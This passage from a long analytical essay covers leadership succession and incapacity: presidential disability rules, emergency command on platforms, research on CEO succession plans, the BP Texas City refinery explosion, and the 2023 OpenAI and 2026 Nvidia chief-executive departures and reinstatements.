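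President Eisenhower, who had a heart attack in 1955 and a stroke in 1957, made a private agreement with Vice President Richard Nixon and published it in 1958. Eisenhower would declare his own inability if he could. If he couldn't, Nixon would decide whether to take over, after whatever consultation seemed appropriate. Eisenhower would decide when to come back. The agreement was quick and simple, but its legal force was doubtful. It also depended on trust between the two men, and it left the decision about returning to the person whose judgement might be impaired.

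Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment is more cautious:

1. The vice president and a majority of the Cabinet declare in writing that the president is unable to serve. The vice president takes over at once. Congress can pass a law to replace the Cabinet with some other body for this purpose.
2. The president can reply in writing that there is no inability. He then gets his powers back, unless the vice president and a majority of the Cabinet (or the other body) repeat their declaration within four days.
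3. If they do, Congress has 21 days to decide, plus up to two days to assemble if it isn't in session. The president returns unless two-thirds of both houses vote to keep the vice president in charge.

On the usual reading, the vice president keeps the powers while the dispute lasts, so the country has an acting leader throughout. But overruling a president who objects takes a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress, whereas impeachment needs only a simple majority in the House of Representatives before the two-thirds vote in the Senate. The drafters wanted to stop a Cabinet from using illness as an excuse for a coup, and the high bar does make that harder. It can also keep a confused president in power, as long as the president can sign a letter contesting the finding and has the support of more than a third of one house.

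The cabinet members who must start the process are badly placed to do so. They see the president often enough to notice a decline, but they owe him their jobs and he can dismiss them. Nobody used Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment in its first fifty years, even on the afternoon in 1981 when the president was unconscious.

A company's board has an easier task in one respect, because it can remove a chief executive without proving incapacity. But directors may see the chief executive only a few times a year, and the executives who work with the chief executive every day face the same problem as Wilson's Cabinet. An agreement made while the leader is healthy, like the medical release in the chemical company's case, gives the board some evidence even if no subordinate dares to speak up.

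When a platform is on fire, someone in the control room has to judge whether the commander is still fit to lead, because no panel of doctors or directors can meet in time. In *Practical Emergency Management* (1995), Larken, a retired rear admiral who ran a command-training company, describes how some managers freeze under pressure in exercises, while others deny that there is a problem or busy themselves with trivial tasks. The outward signs of stress are slight at first, so a commander who is tidying up the list of missing people may look hard-working while losing control of the emergency.

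Many airlines partly address this problem by training pilots to challenge a colleague who is flying the aircraft wrongly, and to take over if the colleague doesn't respond properly to a second challenge. Pilots can apply this rule in seconds, without making a medical judgement. Because the rule makes taking over a duty, the junior pilot doesn't have to decide whether to be disloyal.

An emergency deputy on a platform could follow a similar rule. If smoke is entering the refuge, the deputy asks the commander for a decision on evacuation, asks again a minute later, and then gives the order. The rule is harder to apply than in a cockpit, where both pilots know the correct altitude. A commander who answers "not yet" may have frozen, or may have seen a lifeboat crew caught in the fire outside. The company can make this easier by agreeing in advance on a few measurable triggers, such as a level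 of smoke in the refuge or a loss of contact with the control room. Once a trigger is met, the people in charge of each group may lead them out without permission.

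## Does succession planning improve results?

Companies with succession plans tend to change chief executives more smoothly, but researchers have struggled to show that the plans are the reason. Nearly all their studies measure profits, share prices or how long a chief executive lasts, which are poor measures of safety. The US investigation of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery examined leadership turnover and safety directly, but only at one site.

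### Companies that publish a plan

In *CEO Succession Roulette* (2022), Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li studied 3,280 changes of chief executive at US listed companies between 1994 and 2010. They searched the companies' filings and counted a change as planned only if the company had disclosed a succession plan at least a year earlier and referred to it when describing the change. About 13% qualified.

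The study then compared chief executive changes at companies with and without a succession plan, allowing for differences such as company size, profitability, debt and the old chief executive's age. Companies with a plan were 6.6 percentage points less likely to have forced the chief executive out, in a sample where 28% of departures were forced. They were also 7.1 points less likely to appoint an interim chief executive, which happened in 20% of changes overall. Other senior executives were also less likely to leave in the next two years, though this result was weaker. Companies with plans were no more likely to promote an insider.

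Share prices were also steadier at companies with plans. In the year of the change, their annual volatility (the standard deviation of daily returns, scaled up to a year) averaged 43%, compared with 52% at the other companies. When Cvijanović and colleagues compared similar companies, the gap shrank from nine percentage points to about five, so other differences between the companies seem to account for much of the original gap.

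New chief executives stayed about 11% longer at companies with succession plans. Cvijanović and colleagues treat this as a sign that they suited the company better. That may be right, but a bad chief executive with a weak board can also stay a long time.

They also claim that planning makes boards readier to dismiss a chief executive who does badly. The figures support this for the three years before the end of 2006, when the SEC made companies disclose more about executives' performance targets. If a company's shares lagged the market by 50 percentage points, the chance of a dismissal rose by about 2.9 percentage points with a plan and 2.0 without one. In the next three years, the increase hardly changed for companies with plans but grew to about 4.3 points for the others, so boards without plans had become more responsive to poor share performance. Boards with plans still responded more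 strongly to poor profits, so the evidence is mixed.

The study's definitions also cause some problems. It counts any successor replaced within a year as an interim, which includes a permanent appointee who failed after ten months but excludes a caretaker who stayed for 14. The requirement that the company mention its plan may favour smooth changes, because a board that has just fired its chief executive over a scandal has little reason to mention its planning. Cvijanović and colleagues report that companies followed their disclosed plans in virtually all cases, which would limit this bias, but they had to rely on what the companies wrote.

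They also argue that investors learn faster whether a new chief executive suits the company when it has a succession plan. Volatility fell clearly in the first year at companies with plans but not clearly afterwards, while at companies without plans it fell clearly in the first and third years. However, the first-year falls were similar in size, and the group with plans was only about a fifth as large as the other, so its later falls may have been real but too small to detect.

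### Did the plans cause the difference?

Larger and older companies, and those with more independent directors, were more likely to have a succession plan. Companies whose chief executives had served for a long time or owned a lot of shares were less likely to have one, which may be because a powerful chief executive can discourage the board from discussing a replacement. Companies with plans may therefore have had better boards in the first place, and a good board might manage a change of chief executive well with or without a written plan.

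To compare similar companies, Cvijanović and colleagues used *propensity-score matching*. They estimated how likely each company was to have a plan, given its size, ownership, board and other characteristics. They then matched each company that had a plan with up to five that didn't, choosing those from the same industry and year with the closest estimated likelihoods. The results hardly changed. At companies with a plan, forced departures were 5.6 percentage points less likely and interim appointments 8.1 percentage points less likely.

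Matching can only account for factors the researchers can measure. Their data include the share of independent directors, but not whether those directors ask awkward questions. Matching also doesn't fully separate the effects of a good plan from those of an easy departure. A chief executive who has always intended to retire at 65 gives the board years to prepare, and would probably have left quietly even without a plan.

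Secrecy may instead hide some of the benefit, because a company with an excellent private plan is counted among those without plans, which makes the two groups look more alike.

Investors seem to like succession plans. Share prices rose slightly in the three days around a company's first disclosure of a plan, but companies that chose to publish one probably expected a good reception. When the chief executive later left, the market reacted no differently at companies with plans than at those without. Cvijanović and colleagues suggest that the share price already reflected the plan by then, but the plan may instead have made little difference to the company's value.

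McConnell and Qi used the SEC's 2009 change of position on succession proposals as a natural experiment, since individual boards did not choose its timing. They found that disclosing succession planning increased the value of some companies, but not all.

Planning can also cause harm. *A Model of CEO Succession Planning as a Risky Investment* lists the drawbacks, which include the time it takes from the board and the chief executive, conflict between them and disruption to the organisation. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, but it helps balance the advice of search firms.

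### What happens after a sudden death?

Boards often dismiss a chief executive because the company is already in trouble, so it is hard to separate the effects of the dismissal from the effects of the trouble. Sudden deaths, such as from a car crash or heart attack, are much closer to random events, so they give researchers some of their cleanest comparisons.

Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, found 152 sudden deaths of chief executives at US listed companies between 1980 and 2012. Over the four trading days around the news, share prices fell by an average of 1% relative to the market, which could easily be chance. But a tenth of the companies lost at least 13%, and another tenth gained at least 11%.

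| Who died, or where | Average four-day change relative to the market |
|---|---|
| Chief executive under 59 | −3.4% |
| Chief executive over 65 | +4.4% |
| Founder in the younger group | −5.9% |
| Founder in the older group | +7.0% |
| Smallest third of companies | −6.7% |
| Largest third of companies | +1.6% |

The gains are more troubling for boards than the losses. Investors often welcome a chief executive's death, which they would never do if boards always had the right person in charge at the right pay. This suggests that many boards keep a chief executive too long, especially one who is both old and long-serving. An emergency plan does not address this problem. Anterasian and Ogden recommend a more relevant plan, for accelerated succession when a board begins to doubt its chief executive.

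Investors' first reactions were fairly well informed. Over the next three years, the third of companies with the worst price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, and the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. On average, though, profits hardly changed.

Jenter and colleagues also found that the boards took a median of 15 days to name a permanent successor. About a third of the companies named someone within a week, always an insider, but about a fifth took more than six months. Neither the speed of the appointment nor the choice between an insider and an outsider made a statistically significant difference to the share price.

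This result is evidence against the view that a ready successor is worth a lot to shareholders, but it isn't decisive. Companies badly hurt by a leader's death may hurry to name a replacement, which would make quick appointments look worse than they are. Speed is also an imperfect sign of planning, since a board may appoint someone quickly in a panic or spend three months on a search because its plan calls for one.

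A direct test would compare sudden deaths at companies with and without plans, and there are too few deaths for that. Suppose one in eight of the 152 companies had a plan, roughly the share in Cvijanović and colleagues' sample. That gives 19 companies with a plan and 133 without. If the price changes follow a bell curve, the spread that Jenter and colleagues report implies a standard deviation of about 9.4 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the difference would have to be about

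2.8 × 9.4 × √(1/19 + 1/133) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

A succession plan that saved shareholders 2% of the company's value would be well worth having, but this study would probably not detect an effect of that size. Many earlier studies covered only 25 to 80 chief executives.

The quality of the board may matter more than the speed of the appointment. Borokhovich, Brunarski and colleagues (2006), in *The Importance of Board Quality in the Event of a CEO Death*, found that share prices reacted better to a senior executive's death when the board was more independent. Board independence mattered most when there was no apparent successor and the company was doing badly. Investors may have trusted these boards to choose a good successor. The sample combined 75 chief executives with 86 other executives, so the findings are weaker evidence about chief executives alone.

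### When the chief executive is ill

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) used hospital records to study how chief executives' absences affected 12,753 Danish companies between 1996 and 2012. Chief executives usually return after a hospital stay, so the effect of their absence can be studied without a change of leader. Profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was in hospital. The effects were larger for younger chief executives and in growing or family-controlled companies. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect.

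Bennedsen and colleagues conclude that contingency plans for chief executives are valuable, which is plausible but goes beyond their evidence. A chief executive's absence can harm a company even if no plan would reduce the harm, for example because the executive's main contribution is personal relationships with customers. The companies studied were also small and medium-sized, according to INSEAD (2020), the business school where one of the researchers works, and a large company has more people who can step in.

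Jenter and colleagues found 80 chief executives of US listed companies who died after a publicly reported illness. Half of the illnesses lasted more than about 140 days. When the companies announced the chief executive's departure or death, their share prices rose by an average of 2% relative to the market. Investors appear to have wanted many of these chief executives to leave sooner, and the boards may have been as reluctant to act as Wilson's Cabinet was.

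Davidson, Tong and colleagues found in *Ignoring Rules of Succession* that former chief executives were more likely to take over when illness or injury forced a succession than when the succession was expected, and that investors reacted well to their return. This gives some support to keeping a retired chief executive on the emergency list.

### Interim leaders

*The use of an interim CEO during succession episodes and firm performance* (Ballinger and Marcel, 2010) found that US listed companies often use interim chief executives and perform worse while the interim is in charge. One explanation is that nobody makes big decisions. Esade's *Why boards hesitate to replace struggling CEOs after interim leadership* quotes an interim who "didn't want to stack the company with expensive talent" just before a permanent appointment. Ambitious managers may also leave because they are competing for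 the top job or dislike the uncertainty.

*Lame Duck CEOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports a similar complaint from some market participants, who worry that important decisions stall when a chief executive announces their departure before the board has a successor. The argument is reasonable, but companies that were slow to appoint a successor after a sudden death did not clearly do worse, so delay may not always do harm.

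Companies may also do poorly under interim chief executives because boards are more likely to need them when something has already gone wrong. According to a strategy+business summary of their study, Intintoli, Zhang and Davidson found no poor performance under interims who replaced a chief executive the board had forced out. Removing a bad chief executive may help enough to offset the disruption. After voluntary departures, operating results were worse, but share prices were not significantly worse.

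The effects of appointing an interim chief executive may outlast the interim, however. According to *Are boards reluctant to remove poorly performing successors to interim CEOs?* (2026), chief executives who follow an interim are considerably less likely than others to lose the job early because of poor performance. Directors seem to fear that another change would hurt the company further. That fear may be justified, since early exits by these successors tended to coincide with a fall in the company's market value. A board that was unprepared for one departure may therefore find it harder to correct a bad choice of successor.

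### Leadership turnover at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud. The cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, examined the leadership of BP's Texas City refinery in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). It cited a separate panel's finding that the refinery had had nine plant managers since 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003. BP had also merged with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, and broken up Amoco's central safety department. In 2001 BP put the refinery and four chemical plants under one director, but reversed this in 2004.

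Weeks before the explosion, the refinery's managers asked the consultancy Telos why safety was so hard to manage there. Telos replied, "We have never seen an organization with such a history of leadership changes", and thought the instability made protecting people very difficult. This is unusually good evidence of its kind because Telos wrote it before anyone knew there would be a disaster.

BP's own policy required managers to check how organisational changes would affect safety, but they generally discussed the changes without doing the formal review. Federal process safety rules covered changes to chemicals, equipment and procedures, but not to people or organisation. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had reviewed its organisational changes. Britain's nuclear rules require such reviews. In the US chemical industry, a 2002 survey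 found that only 44% of companies covered organisational change in their systems for managing change.

Turnover was one problem among many. The start-up went ahead with faulty instruments, tired operators, too few staff and no qualified supervisor present. BP had cut spending at the ageing refinery for years, and after three major accidents there in 2004 its executives told the site to cut the next year's capital budget by another 25%. Managers missed several chances to replace the old vent system, and the Board blamed budget pressure for some of those decisions. A manager with ten years in the job might have made the same choices on the same budget.

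A change of leader even helped at one point. The director who arrived in 2002 saw that the refinery's equipment was "in complete decline" and ordered a study, which warned of a possible major accident. The same director was running the refinery by 2004. When the explosion happened, the refinery's leader had known about the danger for more than two years, and greater continuity in leadership had not been enough to remove it.

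### How much of this applies to safety?

Financial results can improve while a plant becomes more dangerous. If a new manager saves money by postponing inspections, profits rise at once, but a resulting leak may come five years later, under another manager. A study that measures the share price over four days, or profits over two years, could count this succession as a success.

Ordinary safety statistics have a similar weakness. Before the explosion, Texas City's rate of recorded injuries was a third of the industry average, but that rate mostly reflects frequent, minor accidents such as falls. It was the only safety measure in the site's bonus scheme for 2003 and 2004, while half of the bonus depended on controlling costs. Managers came and went quickly, and those targets gave them little reason to spend money on a danger that might not cause an accident until after they had left.

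The figures from the business studies therefore do not apply to safety. Cvijanović and colleagues' work does not show that a succession plan makes an accident 7% less likely, or less likely at all. Researchers could test the effect on safety better by following many plants through changes of manager and counting overdue inspections and leaks of flammable material. Texas City had more than 80 such leaks in 2000 and 2001, so researchers would not have to wait for explosions to collect data.

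A bad succession could plausibly harm safety in some of the same ways it harms a business. An interim leader who puts off expensive decisions may put off replacing a corroded pipe. Senior managers who leave after a change at the top may take knowledge of the plant with them. The risk is probably greatest where the departing leader personally approved hazardous work, as in the invented chemical company. It should be smaller where qualified people below the chief executive make those decisions and stay in their posts.

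## What happened when OpenAI and Nvidia lost their chief executives?

OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and agreed within five days to take him back. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use to train their models. Its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 and returned after 11 days. Each board named an interim chief executive when it announced the departure, but neither appointed a permanent successor before the former one returned.

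### OpenAI, 17 to 22 November 2023

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled all of OpenAI, including the subsidiary that employed the staff and took investors' money. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

Three of the nine directors had left earlier that year, and the rest had not replaced them. The remaining six were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and chair of the board; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the outsiders had four of the six votes, enough to remove Altman.

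Sutskever described the preparations in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He wrote the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He did not show the memo to Altman. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the directors kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out.

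The secrecy left almost no time to prepare anyone else. The board told Murati on the Thursday night that she would become interim chief executive the next day. It did not warn the other executives, and Microsoft reportedly found out only moments before the public.

At noon on Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had fired him. The board then announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, without giving examples. It also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay as president. He resigned that evening, and several senior researchers followed.

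Executives spent the weekend pressing the directors for details and got few. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that Altman's dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's safety practices. Murati sided with Altman and reportedly planned to hire him back.

Meanwhile, the directors were looking for a permanent leader. According to news reports at the time, they asked Dario Amodei, a former head of research at OpenAI who runs the rival developer Anthropic, to replace Altman and merge the two companies, and he declined. Sutskever remembered a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would put them in charge of OpenAI, but he did not know which side had approached the other first. He testified that he opposed the idea and that the other directors were more favourable. The board was discussing the merger within days of dismissing Altman,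 though a board would normally take months to decide whether to merge with a competitor.

On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, reportedly after at least two other technology executives turned the job down. Shear had never run an AI developer. He promised to hire an independent investigator to report within 30 days.

Hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. The company was also willing to hire their colleagues. By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. The signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.

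The letter shows that the board could not have kept OpenAI running for long without Altman. It is weaker evidence that he was a good chief executive. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his departure put the sale at risk. Anyone who refused to sign would also have stood out.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Altman did not regain his board seat at that point. Microsoft later received a non-voting seat.

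### What the outside review found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

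The lawyers also criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning the people most affected and without letting Altman respond. The lawyers found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever's testimony supports this finding, since he said he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

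The new directors had already taken Altman back when the review began, so a finding that he had to be removed would have been awkward for them. The criticism of the old board's process is better supported, because one of the four directors who removed him has since said much the same under oath.

### Nvidia, 8 to 23 November 2026

Nvidia's directors had clear legal power to replace Huang. *Nvidia had no succession plan when Jensen Huang quit* (Tully, 2026) reports that each share carries one vote and that Huang held about 3.5% of the shares. *What Happened Behind Nvidia's Closed Doors Before Jensen Huang Resigned?* (Outlook India) reports that ten of the 11 directors counted as independent and that a majority of the board could dismiss an officer without cause, so six votes would have been enough. In practice, Huang was much harder to replace. He had led Nvidia for 33 years, and he once said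 about 60 people reported to him directly, according to Observer.

On Sunday 8 November Nvidia announced an independent investigation into press reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. The board had no reason to believe that the company's secrets or national security had suffered, and expressed confidence in Huang. Two days later the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz.

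The board's confidence in Huang lasted about three days. It reportedly met late on Wednesday to decide whether to remove him, though nobody has published minutes or a record of a vote. The directors accepted his resignation that day and announced it on Thursday 12 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). Colette Kress became interim chief executive and remained finance chief. The board also appointed its first chair, Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, and began searching for a permanent successor.

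Jones explained the resignation five days later, on a call with investors. Engadget's *NVIDIA's board chair says the company is not considering reinstating Jensen Huang* quotes him as attributing it to the disclosure of personal behaviour "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct". By then, press reports had described two relationships, one with a senior Nvidia executive. Huang testified in December that he had not volunteered his relationships to the board, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. The directors may therefore have had very little time to decide what to do.

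### Did Nvidia have a plan?

Nvidia had no settled plan for a permanent successor, and the former chief executives Tully interviewed were astonished that nobody had spent years training for the job. It is less clear whether the company had an emergency plan. One interviewee thought the directors had panicked and named whoever was available, but he was guessing from outside. The board created the post of chair on the day it announced Kress's appointment, so some of the arrangements were new, but her name could have been in a confidential plan for years.

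Nvidia is listed on Nasdaq, so it did not have to publish a succession policy. Its history also made planning less likely. In Marketplace's *Nvidia did not have a succession plan. Why?*, the management professor Jo-Ellen Pozner argues that directors may come to see a founder as untouchable, and that long-serving directors and early investors can be poor at checking a founder's power. The law professor Jill Fisch adds that preparing successors means letting other executives make decisions, which a chief executive may resist. Huang had objected to succession planning.

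### Kress's 11 days in charge

Kress had been finance chief since 2013 and knew the company well, though she had never run a business of her own. She joined calls to reassure customers and suppliers, according to *Colette Kress, the CFO who challenged Jensen Huang's bets* (2026), a Reuters report published by Interaksyon. Anonymous sources told Reuters that she had often resisted Huang's largest financing deals. Several analysts and investors approved of her as a calming stand-in but doubted she would take the technical risks that had made Nvidia successful.

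She wrote to the staff and called a company-wide meeting for 18 November. Jones told investors on the 17th that the board had hired the search firm Heidrick & Struggles and wanted a permanent chief executive quickly, but would not rush the choice. The company also reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier. Those results can't be used to judge Kress, because the quarter ended on 25 October, while Huang was still in charge.

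Shortly before the call, Huang had apologised for creating problems for the board and offered to return, writing that he would be honoured to do so if the directors wanted him. Mint's *End of the road for Jensen Huang?* reproduces his statement. Jones replied on the call that the board did not intend to reinstate him. By then an online petition for his return had more than 180,000 signatures, according to NDTV Profit's *Will Jensen Huang Return To Nvidia As CEO?*. Musk and many other founders of technology companies also supported him. On 20 November President Trump publicly urged Nvidia to rehire him.

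### The fall in the shares

Nvidia's shares fell by more than 14% early on 12 November, to $148.80, but finished the day down only 4.3%. By the investor call, they were down about 11% since the resignation. They then fell much further despite results that beat analysts' forecasts, and had their worst week since 2008.

Nvidia's share price rose by about 30%, to around $166, when the board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November (Moran, 2026, *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). These figures imply that the price had fallen by roughly a quarter, from about $173 just before the resignation became public to about $128 just before his return. Around half of that fall came after Jones had ruled Huang out.

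Nvidia had other bad news that quarter, so the whole fall in its share price should not be treated as a measure of Huang's value to the company. In the same week, Kress told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200, a licensed chip, to China, *The Wall Street Journal* reported an investigation by the SEC, and California's attorney general served a subpoena. Shares in other AI companies were also falling, partly because investors worried that Nvidia would stop financing its customers. The jump on the 23rd is better evidence because it followed a single announcement, though it may also have reflected relief that the White House was on the company's side.

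### The reinstatement

The board's vote on 23 November was unanimous. Nvidia said the directors had met Huang several times and were satisfied with his candour and his ability to lead. They had also received "input from senior levels of the United States government", which made them confident that his return posed no risk to national security.

Huang regained his posts as chief executive, president and director. Jones stayed on as chair, and Kress returned to being only finance chief. The board promised to complete its investigation. It had recently set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security, and began looking for a chief compliance officer, a new post that will report to the nominating committee.

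Accounts of the government's part differ. Trump told CNBC that he had spoken to the board and "made the deal". He also said the directors were easy to convince once the share price was falling, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Huang denied that Trump had pressured them. IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* notes that Nvidia did not name the officials it had consulted or disclose what they had told the board.

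A board cannot easily find out for itself whether a foreign intelligence service has compromised its chief executive, so asking the government was sensible. But the assurance came from an administration whose president was campaigning for Huang's return. British bank regulators use a published test to assess new chief executives, whereas Nvidia's shareholders do not know what test, if any, the officials used.

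Huang testified to two House committees on 1 December and to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Senators also questioned him about the missing succession plan, according to VietNamNet's *Ông Trump lên tiếng về phiên điều trần của CEO Nvidia*. Nvidia's general counsel appeared before the House committees on 2 December. Afterwards, Representative Brian Mast compared the company's export controls to those of a maker of video-game chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). If he is right, Nvidia needed the new committee and compliance post regardless of who was chief executive. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, plans further public hearings once his party takes control of Congress in January.

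### The two cases against the six steps

OpenAI's directors decided to remove Altman without hearing from him, using evidence that came largely from one colleague. Nvidia's directors opened an inquiry but weakened it by expressing confidence in Huang the same day. Either board could have put its chief executive on paid leave while lawyers investigated. This would have given the stand-in clear authority for a limited time, and the board would not have had to decide within a week whether the departure was permanent. Leave might not have calmed OpenAI's staff, but Altman would have had less reason to accept a job at Microsoft.

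**Passing authority to a stand-in.** Both companies immediately had a new chief executive. At OpenAI, Murati was a plausible choice because she knew the technology and the staff, but she did not support the dismissal that had put her in the post. A board that dismisses a chief executive needs a stand-in who is willing to serve, and it also needs to know whether that person would still serve if the staff revolted. OpenAI's directors had one evening to ask Murati, and by Sunday they needed a second interim chief executive.

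Neither company published a delegation of authority for its stand-in. If OpenAI's board had reserved the hiring of senior executives to itself, Murati could not have planned to bring Altman back without its consent. At Nvidia, Kress was both chief executive and finance chief for 11 days. US law requires the holder of each post to certify a listed company's accounts, and ONR asks nuclear companies to look for this kind of conflict when they combine roles. Jones's appointment as chair helped a little, because the board now had a leader from outside management.

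Nvidia communicated its change of chief executive better than OpenAI did. It announced the stand-in, the chair and the search together, and Kress and Jones both wrote to the staff. Its main omission was the reason for the resignation, which investors did not learn for five days. OpenAI was a private company, so the US rule against selective disclosure did not stop its directors from telling Microsoft in confidence that they planned to fire Altman. If they had done so on Thursday, they might have learned that Microsoft would take his side.

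OpenAI's directors approached candidates for permanent chief executive over a weekend, while they were losing their own authority. Nvidia's board began a normal search, and Reuters mentioned the Nvidia executive Ian Buck and the heads of two other chip companies as possible successors. The board abandoned the search within two weeks.

**Handing authority back.** Katz and McIntosh would let the people who judged a leader unfit decide when to restore the leader's authority. At OpenAI, three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board as part of the agreement on his return. Altman stayed off the board for almost four months, until WilmerHale had finished its investigation. Nvidia's directors decided both to withdraw Huang's authority and to restore it, but they did not wait for their own inquiry to finish. The lawyers expected it to take four to six weeks, so it was unlikely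 to finish before 8 December. Huang rejoined the board two weeks before that date, which made him a colleague of the directors who were investigating him.

Nvidia's directors would probably find it hard to remove Huang again if the inquiry went badly for him. They have told shareholders that he is the right person to lead the company, and they have seen what happened to the share price without him. The export-control committee might still be able to limit what he does if its members are willing to disagree with him.

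### How the cases differ

OpenAI's board gave way sooner than Nvidia's, even though its directors were legally free to ignore investors, while Nvidia's shareholders elect the board and can vote against directors who lose them money. Microsoft was ready to employ OpenAI's staff, and if they had left, the directors would have controlled an organisation with hardly any employees. A non-profit board can put its mission ahead of profit only if enough people will keep working for it.

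Huang resigned while Nvidia's board was reportedly considering removing him, so the legal difference between his resignation and Altman's dismissal mattered less than it might seem. Huang's resignation did spare the directors from having to defend a decision to fire him, and it let him present his return as an offer to them. Altman's supporters could attack OpenAI's board for dismissing him without an explanation.

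In 2023 much of OpenAI's value lay in its employees, about 770 people who could have started work elsewhere the following week. Nvidia, by contrast, had chip designs, factories under contract and, according to Kress, supply agreements to the end of the decade. Its operations could continue for months without Huang, even if investors doubted its strategy.

The possible harm differs too. A chief executive at a model developer may decide whether to release a dangerous system. OpenAI did not publish its first safety framework until the month after the crisis, so outsiders could not tell which release decisions Murati or Shear had the power to make. At a chip maker, the more immediate danger is that restricted chips reach buyers the government wants to exclude. There is no public evidence that the change of leader caused a safety failure in either case, but 5 and 11 days are short periods in which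 to look for one.

### Would a ready successor have changed the outcome?

A succession plan would probably not have helped at OpenAI. The board already had a capable insider in Murati, and telling her six months ahead would not have persuaded her colleagues that Altman deserved to go. A successor who had agreed to the dismissal in advance, and whom the senior researchers trusted, might have kept more of the staff. But the directors could not have arranged that without telling more people, one of whom might have told Altman. A proper inquiry and an explanation they were willing to publish would have helped them more.

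A ready successor might have made a difference at Nvidia. The board was asking investors to wait for an unknown person, and each day of falling prices made Huang's return more attractive. If the board had named an experienced technical leader whom customers already knew on 12 November, investors could have compared that person with Huang. Quick appointments did not clearly help share prices after chief executives died suddenly, but none of those boards had a popular former chief executive asking for his job back with the president's support.

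An emergency plan alone would have made little difference at Nvidia, because Kress took over at once and the company kept working, whether or not the directors had such a plan.

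## Who can replace the head of an AI developer, and who would take over?

In most American companies, only the board can dismiss the chief executive, so a shareholder who wants a new one has to persuade the board or replace it. A board can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon, but replacing the board may take months unless one person or group controls enough votes to do it at once. AI developers differ mainly in who has that control.

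Directors also need someone to appoint. Mohammad Fheili, a risk strategist interviewed by The National after Nvidia took Huang back, argues that a board with a replacement ready is freer to judge its chief executive fairly and to act on what it finds. If he is right, a board without one may tolerate bad conduct to avoid a vacancy, and so has less power in practice than its legal documents give it.

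### OpenAI and its Foundation

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, but the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them at any time.

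Suppose that some directors want to dismiss Sam Altman. There are two ways to do it:

1. The company's board votes to dismiss him and names an interim chief executive. It doesn't need the Foundation's permission.
2. If the company's board refuses, the Foundation's board removes the directors who object and appoints others. The new board then dismisses him.

The second route adds less than it seems to. When the structure began, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and Altman sat on both. If the company's board had voted to keep him, the second route would have required some of the same directors to change sides. Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed the restructuring, secured a commitment that within a year at least two Foundation directors would not be on the company's board, which is enough to raise an objection but too few to carry a vote.

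If Altman died or fell seriously ill, the company's board would choose a stand-in. The Foundation would become involved later only if the directors couldn't agree or chose badly.

The Foundation's wealth gives its directors a reason to avoid conflict with OpenAI's chief executive. The Indian Express's *OpenAI expands COO Brad Lightcap's role* reports that a funding round in spring 2026 valued OpenAI at $852 billion. A quarter share would be worth $213 billion, so most of the Foundation's money depends on the company even if new investors have diluted its stake somewhat. The staff revolt of 2023 showed how quickly a dismissal can threaten the business, and the directors may tolerate a lot from the chief executive to avoid losing the endowment in another revolt.

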